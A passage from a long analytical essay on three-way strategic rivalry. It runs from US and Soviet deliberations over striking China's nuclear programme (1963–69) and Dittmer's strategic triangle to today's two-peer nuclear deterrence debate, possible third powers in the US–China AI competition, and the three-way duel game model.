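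In July, Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that he had raised China whenever he could, without result. He suspected that Khrushchev wanted to use the test ban to isolate Beijing among communist parties and developing countries. That month, the N.Z. Press Association reported that China's official news agency had accused Washington of wooing Moscow to keep China from getting the bomb.

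Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Some think he had no particular step in mind, and Bundy wrote in 1988 that the discussions had been talk without serious planning or intent. But Burr and Richelson found that officials asked for contingency plans for air attacks and worked with Taiwan on a possible commando raid. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled Kennedy musing about sending an anonymous aeroplane. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that Foster also mentioned an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing that the superpowers would pass off as a mistake. The planning shows that the government seriously considered force, though not that Kennedy had decided to use it. Kennedy asked sceptically whether 300 to 500 commandos could reach a site as remote as Baotou without being shot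 down.

The case for attacking China's nuclear programme weakened as officials studied it. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. He added that the United States could not be sure of destroying all of the programme and that China could rebuild it. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes a meeting in September 1964 at which President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but still hoped for joint action with Moscow. The Soviets remained unresponsive, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

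The test surprised American analysts, who had known about the programme for years and photographed its sites from the air. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but China had used enriched uranium. An attack based on their assumptions might have concentrated on the wrong plants. A government that judged a rival's AI project mainly by its chips could make a similar mistake.

### Moscow asks Washington, 1969

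By 1969 the Soviet Union was the country considering an attack on China. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and on 15 March the Soviets counter-attacked with much larger forces. Lüthi (2012), in *Restoring Chaos to History*, puts the Soviet dead in the first clash at more than 31.

China's motive is disputed. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, later blamed the Soviets for starting the fighting. Philip Short, a biographer of Mao Zedong, thought Mao wanted a crisis that would bring him closer to Washington. Lüthi finds no such plan. He describes the ambush as a limited attempt to defend a territorial claim and argues that the Soviets misunderstood it. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, also considers the ambush defensive, arguing that Mao meant to deter the Soviets by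 hurting them but that Moscow took it as aggression.

Moscow then offered talks while hinting at nuclear attack. Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the range and power of Soviet missiles, and in June Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had dismissed the early threats as an empty show of strength. In the summer the Soviets began asking foreign governments and communist parties how they would react to an attack on China. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch how the United States would react. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing a real plan, or both.

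American officials could not agree on an answer. The State Department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet strike below 50 percent. Kissinger wrote in the margin of a memo that the Soviets would not ask such things lightly. William Hyland, on his staff, thought a limited Sino-Soviet war would not be a disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Academic consultants warned that a war could destabilise Asia and Europe, and advised the government to avoid "any whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Allen Whiting, a China scholar, told Kissinger that China would need American help to balance the Soviet Union, which gave Washington an opportunity to improve relations with Beijing.

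On 27 August the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, told the press about the Soviet soundings. Gerson argues that this made the threat credible to China's leaders, who reasoned that Moscow would not ask other governments about an attack it did not intend. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sought a meeting two weeks later, Zhou received him at Beijing airport, and border negotiations followed in October. Gerson counts this as a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make another state do something. But according to Lüthi, Beijing had also just received a friendly message from Nixon through Romania, and it agreed to see Kosygin partly "to whet the appetite of the Americans".

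China's fear of an attack grew after it agreed to talks, whatever its reason for agreeing. Mao and Zhou suspected that Kosygin's diplomacy was cover for a surprise attack, as Japanese diplomacy had been before Pearl Harbor. Most of the leadership left Beijing in October, and on 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert. According to Gerson, it had not done so before or since. No attack came, but Moscow had frightened a government with a weak and vulnerable nuclear force into thinking that war was days away, the situation in which a state has most reason to fire first.

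American silence made this worse. Nixon told his National Security Council on 14 August that he did not intend to "gang up" on China with the Soviets, but he made no public statement. Lüthi shows that Mao and Zhou thought Washington backed Moscow and was waiting to join a war late, on the winning side. Kissinger sent a clearer signal through Pakistan on 10 October, saying that two destroyers would leave the Taiwan Strait, but the message took five weeks to reach Zhou.

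A Chinese author, Liu Chenshan, has claimed that Washington deterred a Soviet attack on China in 1969 by threatening to retaliate against the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. Farley notes in a blog post, *1969 Sino-Soviet War*, that the claim had circulated before. American records make the claim hard to believe. According to Lüthi, the Nixon administration did not decide to rebuke Moscow until 24 September, when the war scare in China was already under way.

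### Dittmer's three triangles

The political scientist Lowell Dittmer set out a general theory of such relationships in *The Strategic Triangle* (1981). Three states form a triangle if each recognises that the other two matter strategically and if any two states' relations with the third affect their relations with each other. Dittmer describes three main patterns. In a *ménage à trois*, all three are on good terms. In a romantic triangle, one state, the pivot, is friendly with two others, the wings, that are hostile to each other. In a stable marriage, two partners are friendly with each other and hostile to the third, the pariah. Later versions of the theory add the case in which all three are enemies.

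Dittmer considers the pivot's position the best and the pariah's the worst. A simple scoring scheme, not taken from Dittmer, illustrates why. A state gets 1 point for each friend and loses 1 for each enemy. It also gets w points if the other two states are enemies, because they will spend effort on each other and compete for its support, and loses w if they are friends. We assume that w is between 0 and 1, so that a state cares more about its own relations than about relations between the other two.

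| Position | Relations | Score | If w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pivot | Friendly with two states that are enemies | 2 + w | 2.5 |
| Member of a *ménage à trois* | All three friendly | 2 − w | 1.5 |
| Partner in a stable marriage | One friend, with a common enemy | w | 0.5 |
| Wing | Friendly with the pivot, hostile to the other wing | −w | −0.5 |
| One of three enemies | All three hostile | −2 + w | −1.5 |
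| Pariah | Hostile to two states that are friends | −2 − w | −2.5 |

If the two wings make peace, the pivot loses 2w, or one point in the last column, while each wing gains two. The pivot therefore depends on a quarrel that both wings would benefit from ending. It can try to prolong the quarrel, but it may lose a friend if either wing catches it. A wing can also improve its position by persuading the pivot to take its side, which makes the other wing a pariah. The pivot should resist, because it would lose two points by choosing a side.

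The scores fit the two preventive-strike episodes fairly well. In 1963 the Soviet Union and China were still allies on paper, and the United States was hostile to both. Harriman was in effect asking Khrushchev to exchange one partner for another, which would have left Moscow with the same score. Khrushchev also had a more direct reason to refuse, since Burr and Richelson think he would have found it politically untenable to discuss action against a fellow communist state. In 1969 all three were enemies, and Beijing was terrified of becoming the pariah.

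Mao asked four marshals, recently pushed out of policy-making, to study China's position in the world. Lüthi identifies their July 1969 report as the first official Chinese analysis to describe a triangle with the two superpowers. The report advised opposing both. After the Soviet soundings became public, the marshals recommended playing "the American card", and in September one of them, Chen Yi, proposed talks with Washington without preconditions.

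The scores don't account for war. They count hostility between the wings as a gain for the pivot, however intense it becomes. A pivot benefits when its rivals spend money and attention on each other, but not if they start a nuclear war.

### What triangular diplomacy gained

Nixon and Kissinger wanted the United States to have more options towards each communist power than either had towards the other. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon visited in February 1972. In May, Nixon went to Moscow and signed the first strategic arms agreements of the Cold War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years.

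Kissinger argued in his memoirs that the opening to China made Moscow more cooperative. The timing of the invitation to the Moscow summit supports his claim. The Soviets had been slow to invite Nixon, but they did so in August 1971, within weeks of his announcement that he would go to China.

The arms agreements are weaker evidence of China's influence, which probably affected their timing more than their terms. The talks began in November 1969. In May 1971, before Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing, the American and Soviet governments announced that they would negotiate limits on missile defences together with some limits on offensive weapons. Soviet leaders wanted recognition as America's equal and had their own reasons to avoid a race in missile defence.

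Nixon got little help on Vietnam, where he most wanted it. Both communist powers continued to arm North Vietnam, which launched a major offensive in March 1972. Moscow still held the summit two weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnamese ports, which is the best evidence that the Soviets valued relations with Washington above their ally's immediate needs. But North Vietnam kept fighting, and the peace agreement of January 1973 left its troops in the South.

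Even the link between the border war and the American opening to China is looser than people later remembered. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* finds the first signs of a softer Chinese line in autumn 1968, months before the Zhenbao clash, when Beijing quickly accepted an American proposal to resume talks. Lüthi thinks that none of the three governments had a worked-out policy in 1969, and that improvisation and misunderstanding brought Washington and Beijing together. Hostility between the Soviet Union and China allowed the United States to become the pivot of the triangle, but American leaders still had to see the opportunity and act on it.

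The position of the United States also had drawbacks. It promised eventually to withdraw its forces from Taiwan, and it told Japan about Nixon's visit only minutes before announcing it. Friendship with one of two rivals can also create military obligations. When India and Pakistan fought in December 1971, with Moscow backing India, Kissinger encouraged China to act in support of Pakistan and indicated that the United States would oppose anyone who interfered. China stayed out. If it had acted and the Soviet Union had responded, Washington would have had to choose between confronting Moscow and losing credibility with Beijing.

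The ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also helped China, which was not a party to it. Nixon had justified his missile-defence plan of March 1969 partly by the need to stop a Chinese attack. The treaty restricted both superpowers' defences, so a small Chinese force had a better chance of getting through. Similarly, an AI agreement between two leading states can make a third state safer even when neither intends it.

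The United States did not keep its advantage as the pivot. In 1975 Mao complained to Kissinger that the Americans were reaching Moscow by standing on China's shoulders. Later in the decade, as its relations with Moscow deteriorated, Washington moved closer to Beijing and became more like a partner in a stable marriage. Moscow and Beijing restored normal relations in 1989, and because they are now aligned, the United States no longer holds the position it had in 1972.

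### Who could be the third corner in AI

If the United States and China are hostile wings in AI, another state or group of states might become the pivot. It would need something that both countries want, which several candidates have, and enough independence to refuse either country, which fewer have.

The makers of chips and chip-making equipment have the most to withhold. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies lead in the memory that AI processors need. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. A decision to sell them would change how fast China could build frontier AI, and in that sense the Netherlands matters more than many larger states.

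It has less freedom to use this power than the example suggests. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking chip exports from Nexperia's factories in China, and European carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips that have little to do with frontier AI, but the dispute showed that China could punish a small supplier for a decision that suited Washington.

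The Gulf states offer money, cheap energy and land for data centres. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised two AI companies, the Emirati G42 and the Saudi Humain, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Part of the Gulf states' bargaining power came from the fear that they might otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. But G42 had agreed to give up Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, and each new shipment of American chips makes it harder for the Gulf states to change sides, so they are now further from being a pivot between the United States and China than they were before they signed.

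India and the European Union are better placed to refuse. India has a huge market, many engineers and a long habit of avoiding alliances. The EU can set conditions for access to its market, and ASML is based there. Neither has AI companies that match the American or Chinese leaders, and both depend heavily on American chips and cloud services. India has also moved towards the American side. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains. The United States launched the group in December 2025, and Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026.

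Russia has little frontier AI to share and no important place in the chip supply chain. It can still offer or withhold restraint, since it could threaten to sabotage one leading power's AI project or help the other do so. Russia could therefore be dangerous to both powers without either much wanting its friendship.

As in Dittmer's triangle, the value of all these positions depends on the two leading powers staying hostile, and during 2025 they often dealt with each other directly. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and reversed the decision in July. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. China has similar leverage through rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It announced much stricter export controls on them in October, but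 after Trump met Xi Jinping it suspended the new rules for a year. If the two powers can trade chips for rare earths, a third state's offer to supply either is worth less. Governments that refused sales to China at Washington's request may also ask why American companies are allowed to make them.

The main objection to calling any of these states a third corner is that the leaders may compete over a country without frontier AI, but that country doesn't shape their relationship. On this view, Abu Dhabi in 2025 resembles the places the superpowers courted during the Cold War more than it resembles China in 1971.

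In 1969 China's nuclear force was rudimentary, and its government was in chaos after three years of the Cultural Revolution. It could not match either superpower in any technology that mattered, but the Soviets still had to take it seriously. They had doubled their conventional forces near the Chinese border in three years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000). China counted as a corner of the triangle because it could tie down one superpower's army and neither superpower could control it.

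The reply rebuts the claim that only frontier capacity counts, but most of the candidates fail the different test it sets. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Gulf states rely on it for security and chips. They can demand more in return for their cooperation, but it is hard to imagine them supplying China against determined American opposition. The EU and India come closest to passing. To pass, the EU would need its member states to act together on export controls, which national governments still largely decide for themselves.

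Control of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain gives a state leverage only until others find a way around it, whereas China's size and location were not going to disappear. Beijing is spending heavily to replace foreign chips and machines. A state that wants to use its position to obtain guarantees, such as access to future systems or a voice in safety rules, therefore has a reason to ask for them early.

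The targets may also be on a third state's soil. In 1969 Moscow could ask Washington to stand aside because the sites it was considering attacking were in China. A government that wanted to disable an American AI project at the Abu Dhabi campus would also have to attack the Emirates. It might sound out the Emirati government first, and the Emirates could then warn Washington, limit what American companies trained there, or keep quiet. If they kept quiet, Washington might suspect them of collusion, as Beijing suspected Washington in 1969.

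## The United States, Russia and China today: deterring two peers at once

In 1969 Soviet bombers practised strikes on China's nuclear sites, but Russia now helps China with technology for detecting incoming missiles. It also supplies fuel for reactors that Washington believes will serve the Chinese weapons programme. *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton's 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists this cooperation among the reasons American planners worry about a nuclear war on two fronts. For decades they sized the American force against Russia and assumed that it would also be enough for China. That assumption becomes harder to defend as China's arsenal grows. Strategists call this the two-peer problem, the difficulty of deterring two rivals of similar strength at once.

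### China's build-up

China's nuclear stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025). The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but found that production slowed in 2024. The stockpile had been growing by about 100 warheads a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). SIPRI estimates that it grew by only about 20 in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. Starting from 620 in January 2026, China would have to add 95 a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030. At 20 a year, it would have 700 by then.

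Writers often cite a second projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. Reif (2026) still uses it as a possibility in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, an Atlantic Council paper. But Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon last published this figure in 2022, and that it assumed China would keep expanding its arsenal at the pace of that time. President Trump went further in November 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, he warned that China could catch up with the United States within a decade, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). To match the American stockpile of 3,700 by then, China would need to add about 300 warheads a year.

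The way China bases its missiles may matter more than the total. Since 2020 it has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon thinks that more than 100 of them now hold missiles, though Korda and his colleagues have not been able to confirm this from commercial satellite images. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre two or three minutes later. That would give China's leaders time to fire the silo missiles before an attack destroyed them, and in December 2024 China practised launching several in quick succession. A missile that leaves in time does not have to survive an attack, but its owner has to trust the warning. (Corruption has also reached the silos, some of which had lids that malfunctioned.)

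Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main enemy. After the 1969 border clashes, that was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once the force could hit Soviet cities, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient and stopped producing both weapons and the material for them. Few of the missiles could reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and during the military reforms of 2015–16 it decided how large its new force would be. If Zhang is right, a change of alignment among three powers can start a build-up even when neither rival has added a weapon, because a force that is adequate against one of them may be nearly useless against the other.

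Some American officials think instead that China wants parity or the ability to coerce its neighbours. Beijing denies this, and repeated in its November 2025 white paper that it keeps its force at the minimum level its security requires. Official statements on either side are poor evidence of motive. The two readings are also compatible, since a force that can survive an American attack could make Washington more hesitant to defend Taiwan, whatever China built it for.

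### Fighting both, or fighting one while the other watches

The two-peer problem covers several dangers. The United States might have to fight Russia and China in separate wars that happen to overlap. Russia and China might collude, planning an attack together or dividing the work. Or one of them might attack or make demands because the United States was busy with the other, which strategists call opportunistic aggression. Collusion would strain the U.S. arsenal most, while the danger from opportunistic aggression depends mainly on what the United States would have left after the first war.

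The evidence for collusion is mixed. China and Russia announced a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine that month, Beijing bought Russian oil and gave Moscow diplomatic support, but according to Litwak it also withheld arms sales and warned Putin against nuclear escalation. Opportunistic aggression is harder to rule out because it requires no agreement. The war in Ukraine is little evidence either way, since American forces were not fighting there. Acton considers the likelihood of either danger debatable, but he accepts that military planners cannot safely ignore these dangers, because the next generation of American weapons will be in service for at least four decades.

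### Why three states cannot all have parity

American and Soviet negotiators based arms control on parity, meaning forces of about the same size. With three states it is unclear what parity would mean. A cautious government might want as many warheads as both its rivals combined, in case they join forces. Suppose the three states hold A, B and C warheads, and the first two both want this. Then

A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C.

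The second condition is that B is at least A + C. Substituting this into the first gives A ≥ A + 2C, so C ≤ 0. Both conditions can be met only if the third state has no weapons.

Krepinevich, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, imagines China reaching 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit that the New START treaty set for the United States and Russia. The United States might then want 3,100 to match Russia and China combined. Russia, facing 3,100 American warheads and 1,550 Chinese ones, would want 4,650, and the United States would respond with 6,200. Each step adds 1,550 warheads, even though China's arsenal stays the same size.

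A weaker demand can be met. Let each state want k times the combined total of its rivals. Adding up the three conditions gives

A + B + C ≥ 2k(A + B + C),

so k can be at most one half, and at exactly one half the three arsenals have to be equal. (With n states the limit is 1/(n − 1).) Equality is therefore possible, but it leaves every state facing twice its own number. Acton thinks the United States could not accept this while it plans to target both rivals' weapons, and that neither rival would sign a treaty that let the United States have more.

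Russia still barely has combined parity, with an estimated stockpile of 4,400 warheads against 4,320 for the United States and China together. The United States has 3,700 against 5,020 for Russia and China, so it does not have combined parity, and it has not officially sought it. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, quote President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, saying that the United States does not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them.

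Targeting can bring back a demand of the same form, however. If a state plans to destroy its rivals' warheads, k becomes the number of its own warheads it must use for each one it destroys. Krepinevich reports that an attacker needs at least two warheads for each silo, and perhaps four. If each missile carries one warhead, k is at least 2, and the states cannot all have enough warheads, whether there are two of them or three. If each missile carries ten, k falls to 0.2 at two warheads per silo, and three equal states could all meet their targeting goals. Each could then destroy both rivals' silo missiles with 40 per cent of its own warheads, so in a crisis all three would have a reason to fire first.

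### What a first strike costs in front of a third state

This example is invented, except for the two warheads per silo. Three states have 1,550 warheads each, all in silos. State A attacks state B with 620 of them, aiming two at each missile and destroying 90% of the missiles it targets. If B's missiles carry five warheads each, B has 310 missiles and A can target them all. If they carry one each, B has 1,550 missiles and the same attack can target only a fifth of them.

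| | A (attacker) | B (victim) | C (bystander) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the attack | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| After it, if B has five warheads per missile | 930 | 155 | 1,550 |
| After it, if B has one warhead per missile | 930 | 1,271 | 1,550 |

The attack improves A's position relative to B only in the first case. In both cases it leaves A weaker relative to C, with 60 per cent of C's strength instead of equality.

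Whether A should care depends on how many weapons it needs to deter C. In 1964 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined assured destruction as killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, which he estimated would require 400 surviving weapons. Suppose C could destroy 60 per cent of A's force in a surprise attack. A would be left with 620 weapons if it had not attacked B, but only 372 if it had, which is below McNamara's requirement. By disarming B, A would have given up its second-strike capability against C. But if C could destroy only 40 per cent, A would still have 558 weapons after attacking B, and the presence of C would do little to restrain it.

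Krepinevich is not reassured by the argument that three nuclear powers would leave one another alone because whichever struck first would be vulnerable to the third. A leader in a crisis may expect to be attacked if they don't strike first. In the example, a state that waits too long is left with 155 warheads against two rivals.

The two arguments fit into one calculation. Let K be A's loss from retaliation if it strikes B first, and H its loss if B strikes first. With only two states, striking looks better once the chance of an attack by B is above K/H, which was one in ten in the earlier example of two vulnerable missile forces. A third state adds a loss R if A has weakened itself by attacking, and a loss S if B's attack has weakened it. The threshold becomes

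(K + R) / (H + S).

With K = 1, H = 10, R = 2 and S = 4, A should strike only if it thinks an attack by B is at least 21 per cent likely, so C makes war less likely. With R = 0.2 and S = 5, the threshold drops to 8 per cent, and C makes war more likely. In general, C restrains A only if R/S is greater than K/H, that is, if using weapons on B would leave A badly exposed to C.

If China and Russia are friendly, the United States would have to worry about Russia after attacking China, but Russia could attack the United States with less fear of China. The United States, as the isolated state, is then the most restrained of the three but also has the most to fear from waiting rather than striking first. Secure submarines would help all three, because they reduce what a state loses by waiting, however many rivals it has.

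Krepinevich would therefore deploy more land-based missiles with a single warhead each, so that an attacker always uses more warheads than it destroys. The planned American land-based missiles will carry one warhead each. China and Russia are instead moving toward missiles that can carry ten or more.

### Whether Washington needs a larger force

Krepinevich makes the simplest argument for a larger American arsenal. If 400 surviving warheads are enough to deter one great power, deterring two takes 800. And if 1,550 deployed warheads guarantee 400 survivors, guaranteeing 800 would take 3,100. The last step is doubtful because it assumes that an attack would destroy the same share of a larger force. That is reasonable for silos but much less so for submarines at sea, where the number of surviving warheads depends mainly on how many boats are on patrol. Krepinevich concedes that submarines might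 solve the problem, but notes that they must eventually return to port.

A better argument starts from American targeting policy. The United States says it does not deliberately target civilians, so McNamara's standard does not describe its war plans. A 2023 Atlantic Council paper on nuclear tripolarity calls the prohibition on targeting civilians a hidden driver of the size of the American force, because the force must be able to absorb an attack and still destroy hundreds of hardened military sites, many of them missile silos. Each new Chinese silo therefore increases the number of warheads the United States needs under this policy, even though devastating China would take no more warheads than before.

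Supporters of counterforce also think it protects allies, because an American president might be more willing to risk nuclear war over Estonia or Taiwan if American weapons could destroy many of the enemy's before they were launched. Planners call this goal damage limitation. Franklin Miller, who helped to design American nuclear strategy and whom Acton quotes, wants the United States to be able to threaten what Russia and China value "separately and in combination". In October 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan body set up by Congress, called the existing modernisation programme inadequate. It recommended preparing to load reserve warheads onto existing missiles, adding options for limited nuclear use and planning for a larger force later. *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (Lyons, 2026) treats the commission's six principles as tests that a force should pass. They include protecting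 allies and hedging against surprises, as well as an assured second strike.

Greg Weaver similarly concludes in *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024) that the United States may need more deployed warheads to deter both rivals from large wars and from limited nuclear attacks. Matthew Kroenig accepts in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) that a larger American force might start an arms race, but he prefers that to a greater risk that deterrence fails.

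Acton answers that the United States can already do unacceptable damage to any combination of adversaries, and that it has low-yield weapons for a limited response. He would have it stop targeting enemy nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, and aim only at conventional forces and the industry that supports a war, which he thinks it almost certainly targets already. His proposal is a good reply to the legal argument, because giving up counterforce would not mean aiming at cities. It would also mean that the United States didn't need more warheads each time China built more silos.

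Acton also objects that counterforce would not work well enough to be worth having. Targeting each of China's 320 new silos with two to four warheads would take 640 to 1,280 American warheads. He estimates that the United States could deploy about 1,000 more from its reserves, and that any further large increase would probably have to wait until the early 2040s. If China built another 320 silos, the United States could not respond quickly. The silos might also be empty when the American warheads arrived. And China would have a strong reason to fire early in a conventional war if it thought the United States was about to attack the silos.

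Reif is more cautious and does not rule out a larger force. A review during President Obama's second term found that the United States could meet its core targeting goals with about a third fewer deployed warheads than New START allowed. Today that would free roughly 500 warheads for China, enough to aim two at each of about 260 of China's 320 silos, many of which may be empty. But the review was done when Washington was less worried about Russia. Reif thinks the case for staying at the present level is good if China stops at about 1,000 warheads and weaker if China builds more.

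He also asks whether the United States needs to limit damage from both rivals at the same time, or could limit damage from one while threatening the other with a lesser but still intolerable retaliation. Much of the dispute depends on the answer. If the aim is to deter nuclear attacks on the United States, Glaser and colleagues have the better argument, because survivable warheads still deter an enemy that buys more of its own. The case for counterforce is stronger when the aim is to reassure allies, who need to believe that Washington would take risks on their behalf. But counterforce requires the ability to destroy a useful share of an enemy's arsenal, and nobody has shown that the United States could do this against two large arsenals with mobile missiles, submarines and early warning.

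A 2026 commentary from the MIT Center for International Studies argues for a US nuclear force that is somewhat larger and certainly more diverse, without matching the Russian and Chinese total. The United States keeps no nuclear weapons in the Pacific for a regional war, while Russia is thought to have one to two thousand short-range weapons. Reif doubts that new American short-range weapons would change Moscow's behaviour much, since Russia seems to rely on its own to offset NATO's stronger conventional forces. He considers it an open question whether they would change China's behaviour.

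### Whether arsenals respond to one another

If each side matched the others' numbers, an American build-up would defeat its own purpose. Kroenig finds little sign of such matching since the Cold War. The United States decided to replace its missiles, submarines and bombers because they were wearing out. It has not matched Russia's nuclear torpedoes or anti-aircraft missiles. China kept to a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands. Some states cannot afford to compete, and others build for reasons of their own; Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built whether or not the Americans did. Kroenig allows a partial exception for shorter-range weapons.

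His evidence counts against a race in numbers, but Zhang describes a different kind of reaction, in which Beijing was responding to American missile defences and to improvements in the ability to find and destroy Chinese missiles. A government in that position may need more warheads even if its rival's stockpile is shrinking. This would explain why China's arsenal stayed small while the superpowers' arsenals were at their largest, and began to grow after the superpowers had cut theirs. It would also mean that American restraint in warhead numbers would do little to reassure Beijing if Washington builds the Golden Dome missile defence at the same time. Some Chinese military researchers now also doubt that their missiles would survive an American strike guided by AI, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA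 des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

Russia's behaviour is consistent with this. Acton notes that Russia has threatened to enlarge its force in response to Golden Dome, but it has also said it will keep to the New START limits as long as the United States does. Russia wants any new agreement to include France and Britain, which would treat the Western arsenals as one side. American planners likewise add China's warheads to Russia's, and both governments assume the worst about how well their possible opponents would cooperate.

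A build-up against one rival can also worry the other. Kristensen and colleagues report that the submarine-launched missile China tested in July 2026 can reach Alaska, Guam and Hawaii, and also Russia and India. Russia has not publicly treated China's build-up as a threat, perhaps because the two countries are on good terms, but China will still have the silos if relations worsen again.

None of this shows how Russia and China would respond to a larger American force, because Washington has not yet deployed one, and New START expired only in February 2026. Kroenig is right that an arms spiral is not certain, but the past thirty years are a weak guide because a treaty limited two of the three arsenals for much of that time and the third was small.

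### Computing capacity is not a stockpile

A state that leads in AI might want as much computing capacity as its two strongest rivals combined, for the same reason that a cautious nuclear power would want combined parity. The same inequalities apply to chips as to warheads, so one state can reach this level if it is far enough ahead, but two cannot both do so unless the third has no chips. The leading state can also lower its rivals' total by refusing to sell them chips, whereas a nuclear power can reduce a rival's arsenal only by agreement or attack.

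The country leading in AI would have some reason to compare its computing capacity with its rivals' combined total. Waltz's doubts about pooling nuclear forces apply less to AI, because two governments could share computing capacity more easily, by dividing up research or training one system together, although each would have to trust the other with the result. But even having more capacity than both rivals combined would be less reassuring than it looks, because a rival may need much less hardware than expected, as DeepSeek did.

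The larger difference is that warheads held for retaliation have no other use, while companies use AI chips every day to earn money and do research. A government can stop building warheads once it has enough that would survive an attack, as Zhang says China did in the 1980s. Companies would keep buying chips even if no foreign rival existed, and there is no amount at which they would naturally stop. A rival therefore learns little about a government's intentions from the size of the country's data centres. It would be much harder than with warheads to tell a reaction to a rival from a build-up with other causes, which is the problem Kroenig describes.

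Civilian data centres could still pose a threat, because a government could take them over in a crisis. The closest nuclear equivalent is a missile with room for extra warheads, which worries Krepinevich because its owner could add them at short notice. Redirecting a data centre could be quicker, but it would interrupt services for the businesses and hospitals that use it. That disruption gives a government some reason to wait and makes a large diversion hard to hide at home.

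The exchange calculation changes most. A third nuclear power may restrain an attacker because a state that fires 620 warheads at one rival no longer has them to deter the other. Sabotaging a rival's data centres with AI doesn't use up the attacker's chips in the same way. The attacker may lose some of its methods as victims repair the flaws it exploited, and it may suffer retaliation. But if it loses little by attacking, R in the formula is close to zero, while being sabotaged first could still leave it behind two rivals instead of one. In that case, adding a third AI power lowers the threshold for striking first.

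## Game models of a third player: the three-way duel and the double deterrence game

In the first-strike calculation, state A works out how exposed it will be to state C after attacking B, and C is assumed to do nothing. A real third state would choose when to act and against whom, and two game models deal with that choice. In the truel, a duel among three gunfighters, each player decides whom to shoot at. In the double deterrence game, which the political scientist Frank Zagare published in 2023, a state defends the existing order against a challenger while another possible challenger waits to see what happens.

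### Why the worst shot should miss

According to Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games*, the truel first appeared in a 1946 puzzle book by Kinnaird, and the economist Martin Shubik named it in the 1960s. In the standard version, set out in Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels*, Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three and Charles every time. They take turns firing in that order until one player is left. Each player knows how well the others shoot, wants to be the last one alive, and may fire into the air.

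Bob and Charles will aim at each other as long as both are alive, because each would rather face Alice at the end. Alice's best move depends on how she would do in that final duel. If she shoots first against Charles, she wins one time in three, since he kills her if she misses. If she shoots first against Bob, she wins at once with probability 1/3. Both miss with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the duel starts again. If x is her chance of beating Bob, then x = 1/3 + (2/9)x, so x = 3/7.

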